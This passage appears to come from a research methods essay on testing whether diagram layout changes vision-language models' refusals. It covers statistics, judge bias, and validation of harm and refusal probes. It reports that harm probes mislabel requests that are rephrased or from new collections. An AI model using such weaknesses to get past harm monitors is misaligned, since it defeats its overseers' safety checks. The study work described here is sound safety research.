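On average, about 23 of the 155 pairs would change to a refusal and 8 to an answer. The exact version of the test, which is better for such small counts, needs about 175 pairs. Testing all five comparisons also makes a false positive more likely. Using a 1% significance level for each comparison corrects for this and raises the number of pairs needed to about 230, or 250 with the exact test.

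Random variation in the model's answers makes the effect harder to detect. If 25% of pairs changed one way and 15% the other, the net effect would still be 10 points, but detecting it at the 5% level would take about 312 pairs. The pairs must also come from separate requests, because ten drawings of one procedure aren't ten independent requests. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues kept all the questions about one chart together when they estimated uncertainty.

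A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that layout has no effect. If 5 of 155 pairs changed in each direction, the estimated effect would be zero, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +4 percentage points, which would rule out a large effect. If 30 pairs changed in each direction, the estimate would still be zero, but the interval would run from about −10 to +10.

A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in the judge. *The Uncontrolled Variable* compared its automated judge with human labels from a related study. The judge overcounted refusals by 4.1 points for typed requests and by 7.8 for requests with images. The difference of 3.8 points could be due to chance, but its 95% interval extends to almost 16. Human labels would therefore be particularly important for measuring a layout effect of only 10 points.

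### What to measure inside the model

Refusal rates can show that layout matters, and researchers may be able to find where its effect begins by examining the hidden states of open models. For each version of a request, they could test whether a probe can read the arrow's direction and measure the strength of the harm and refusal signals.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions differed most in the late layers, so measuring only one layer could miss the distinction. Researchers should read the harm signal at the end of the request, but in a vision-language model the request may end in the image in one version and in the typed text in another. Ending every version with the same typed sentence would give researchers a common place to measure it.

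The average hidden state also differs between text and images, so D'Incà and colleagues subtract a neutral average. Researchers could compute a separate average for each form from neutral requests, then compare how far borderline requests lie from their form's average. But this subtraction removes any shift that affects all requests in one form equally, which may include the attachment effect. Measuring that shift would also require the original states.

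The two diagrams allow a direct causal test because they have the same size and boxes, so their visual tokens line up. Researchers could copy hidden states from the reversed diagram into the model while it processes the original, then check whether its response changes to match the reversed order. As a control, they could copy from a diagram that differs from the original only in an irrelevant arrow, which would show how much the copying itself disturbs the model.

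### Checking the probes

A harm probe can score almost perfectly without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on text-only models. One probe, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, was 99.5% accurate on requests from the same collections as its training data, but recognised only 29.0% of the harmful requests in one new collection and 41.7% in another. On the familiar collections, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

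The team then replaced the harmful content of each request with harmless content but kept the grammar. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the team also rephrased the requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to associate certain phrasing with harm.

A diagram study should include a word-counting classifier as a baseline. If the baseline separates borderline from neutral diagrams as well as a probe does, the probe may be using only the labels. On pairs that differ only in an arrow, the baseline can't do better than 50%, so a higher score from the probe must come from something in the image other than the words.

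Some of Wang and colleagues' failures may come from using a fixed cut-off. If a probe's scores all drop on new data, it can label almost everything harmless and still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) measured how well probes rank requests, without a cut-off. It tested probes on each collection in turn after training them on the others. On a collection where Wang and colleagues' probes for the same Llama model had mostly failed, David and Fomin's probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 81% of the time. More varied training data may also have helped.

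David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, also found that a typed instruction after the request can improve a probe. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the average ranking score by 3.8 points, and asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 3.6. The prompt's final sentence can therefore affect the probes as well as the refusals, which is another reason to keep it the same in every version.

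Researchers can check the whole procedure by randomly shuffling the "forward" and "backward" labels, retraining the probes and testing them on new diagrams. Accuracy should be close to 50%, and a much higher figure suggests that information has leaked from the training set into the test set. If the study reports the best result across many layers and positions, it should do the same for each shuffle. Otherwise, picking the best result raises the real score but not the baseline.

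*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter check, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). For diagrams, each pair of box labels could get a random "direction" that stays the same in every drawing. A probe that scored 80% on real directions and 75% on random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points.

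*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such random tasks look nothing like real language and are best solved by pure memorisation. Low selectivity might therefore show only that a probe memorises well, even if the real information is also present. Testing the probe on label pairs left out of its training is a more direct way to rule out memorisation.

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect information that the model's task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examines this with data in which a grammatical property, such as tense, never varies and so can't help with the task. In a similar test for diagrams, the model would be given a question that doesn't depend on the arrows, such as how many boxes there are. If a probe could still detect the arrows' direction just as well, its success wouldn't be evidence that the model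 uses the direction when deciding whether to refuse.

The probe should also be tested on layouts that were not in its training set. If every training diagram runs from left to right, a probe can learn that an arrowhead on the right means "forward". That rule gives the wrong answer on every diagram that runs from right to left, so the probe would score far below 50% on those diagrams. A probe that had learned which box the arrow points to would do about equally well on both layouts.
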